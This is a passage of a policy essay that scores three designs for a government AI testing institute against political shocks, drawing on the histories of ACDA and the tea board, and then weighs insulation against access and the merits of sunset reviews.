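- The codified unit also belongs to a department, but a statute names its duties and requires it to publish.
- The separate agency has its own statute, budget and seat at interagency meetings. The president can dismiss its director.

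Each faces one of three shocks during a lull, when few voters are watching: a hostile executive, a two-thirds budget cut, or a legislature that wants to merge the institute into a larger body. The table scores what is left of the institute after four years, where 2 means largely intact, 1 means damaged, and 0 means gone or nearly gone. The scores are judgments, and a reasonable person could move many of them by a point.

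| Shock and design | Legal existence | Functions | Expertise | Independent voice | Influence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hostile executive** | | | | | | |
| Executive unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Codified unit | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Separate agency | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| **Two-thirds budget cut** | | | | | | |
| Executive unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Codified unit | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
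| Separate agency | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| **Legislature wants a merger** | | | | | | |
| Executive unit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Codified unit | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Separate agency | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

A hostile president could close the executive unit with a memo or find a use for it, as the Trump administration did with CAISI, so its existence gets a 1. Testing would probably continue on a smaller scale and some specialists would stay. The unit's superiors could stop it from publishing and ignore what it told them, so it gets a 0 on both counts.

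The codified unit is safer because only the legislature can repeal its statute, and its required reports preserve some independent voice. Its department could still carry out the unit's duties halfheartedly, and nobody would have to act on the results. The separate agency gets the same scores for slightly different reasons. The president could replace its director, as Reagan replaced Rostow, and the new director could keep the staff quiet except in the reports required by law. Before *Slaughter*, the agency might have scored a 2 for independent voice if its director was protected from removal.

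The budget cut would leave each institute with $20 million. If the separate agency spent $8 million a year on its own lawyers, security and administration, it would have $12 million left for testing. If each unit within a department spent only $3 million because its department provided the rest, it would have $17 million, about 40 percent more. The agency gets a 0 for expertise because its specialists would have to leave, while those in a department might find work with a neighboring team and come back later.

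The agency could still publish without asking a secretary, but a small, poor agency with no department behind it would struggle to get anyone's attention. The units could draw on some of their secretary's influence. The executive unit faces an added risk that its department will decide what remains is too small to keep as a separate team. This cut is twice as deep as the 30 percent cut that ACDA recovered from in the 1970s, and AI specialists can find other jobs quickly, so ACDA's recovery may not justify better scores for the agency.

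If the legislature wants a merger, the department could absorb the executive unit before a bill is drafted. Some of the testing and staff would remain, and new managers might listen to the staff, but they would have no separate voice. A clause in a spending act could abolish the codified unit. Its functions would be more likely to survive than the executive unit's, because legislators would have to decide what to do with each duty already in the law. Nobody in the codified unit would be senior enough to bargain for more.

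The separate agency could last longer. Helms began pressing for the merger in early 1995 and it took effect in April 1999, so an agency like ACDA might barely still exist after four years. It would have time to negotiate where its functions went and whether its experts could still disagree with the secretary, though some of those experts would leave in the meantime. Its score of 2 for functions may be too high, because ACDA's work continued partly because treaties had to be carried out, while an AI agency would have to get its duties written into the merger law.

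Out of 30 points, the executive unit gets 11, the codified unit 15 and the separate agency 16. The one-point gap between the last two is not meaningful. Much of the benefit of a statute comes from the legal existence column, and without it the totals are 9, 11 and 11 out of 24. On influence alone, the two units each get 2 points out of 6 and the separate agency gets 1. A good design can keep an institute open and reporting, but none of these three designs would do much to make a government listen to it.

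### Insulation and access

The separate agency scores poorly for influence because protecting an agency from political control reduces its access to officials, a conflict that no design fully avoids. Officials confide in people they chose and can control. A president who can't remove a director can still leave the director out of meetings, so a protected institute may be secure but uninformed.

How much an institute needs access to senior officials depends on how it hopes to have influence. The National Transportation Safety Board works mostly through published findings, so it can be effective even when it annoys the president. An adviser on a secret negotiation needs to be included in the discussions. An AI institute does some publishing and some private advising, but its main product is a test result that others can check. It should therefore probably accept less access in return for a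 stronger right to publish, except when it needs to warn the government about an unreleased model.

In 2013 Holum suggested that the head of a small independent arms control agency could also be a top presidential assistant, with a rank like that of the White House budget director. This would bring the agency's expertise close to the president while keeping its staff outside the departments. But the president would choose someone he agreed with, so a president who thought the danger was a hoax would appoint a skeptic, who would then be the agency's main route to the White House.

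### Permanence and sunset reviews

Protections that keep a good institute open can also keep a useless one open. In 1897 Congress created a board of experts to taste imported tea and set standards for its quality. President Nixon tried to abolish the board in 1970, but Congress didn't do so until 1996.

An obsolete AI institute could do more harm than an obsolete tea board. If it kept running tests designed for older models, new models might pass them easily, and the meaningless results would reassure officials and customers. The government might also be slower to start a better institute because it already appeared to have an adequate one.

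A sunset clause like the one in H.R. 9363 is meant to prevent this by forcing Congress to review a body before its law expires. It would also avoid a problem that Justice Neil Gorsuch raised in *Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service. He warned that Congress may need a two-thirds majority to take powers back from agencies that the president now controls, because the president would veto the attempt. Congress would not need that majority if the powers expired on their own.

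But a deadline gives opponents leverage at a predictable time. Texas has put its state agencies through regular sunset reviews since the late 1970s. In 2017 its lieutenant governor held up a bill to keep the state medical board running, to force a special session on other matters, including which bathrooms transgender people could use. Hardly anyone wanted Texas to stop licensing doctors. An AI institute would be more vulnerable than the medical board, because fewer legislators would mind losing it.

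A better arrangement would separate the review from the threat of closure. The institute's statute would have no end date, but its list of required tests would expire every five years. If Congress didn't agree on a new list, the director would choose the tests until it did. A year before each deadline, an outside auditor such as the GAO would report on whether the tests still detected real dangers and whether anyone had used the results. The committees would have to hold a public hearing on the report, and members who thought the institute was no longer needed could then propose a repeal. They would need a majority, which is a fair requirement for closing a body that still works.
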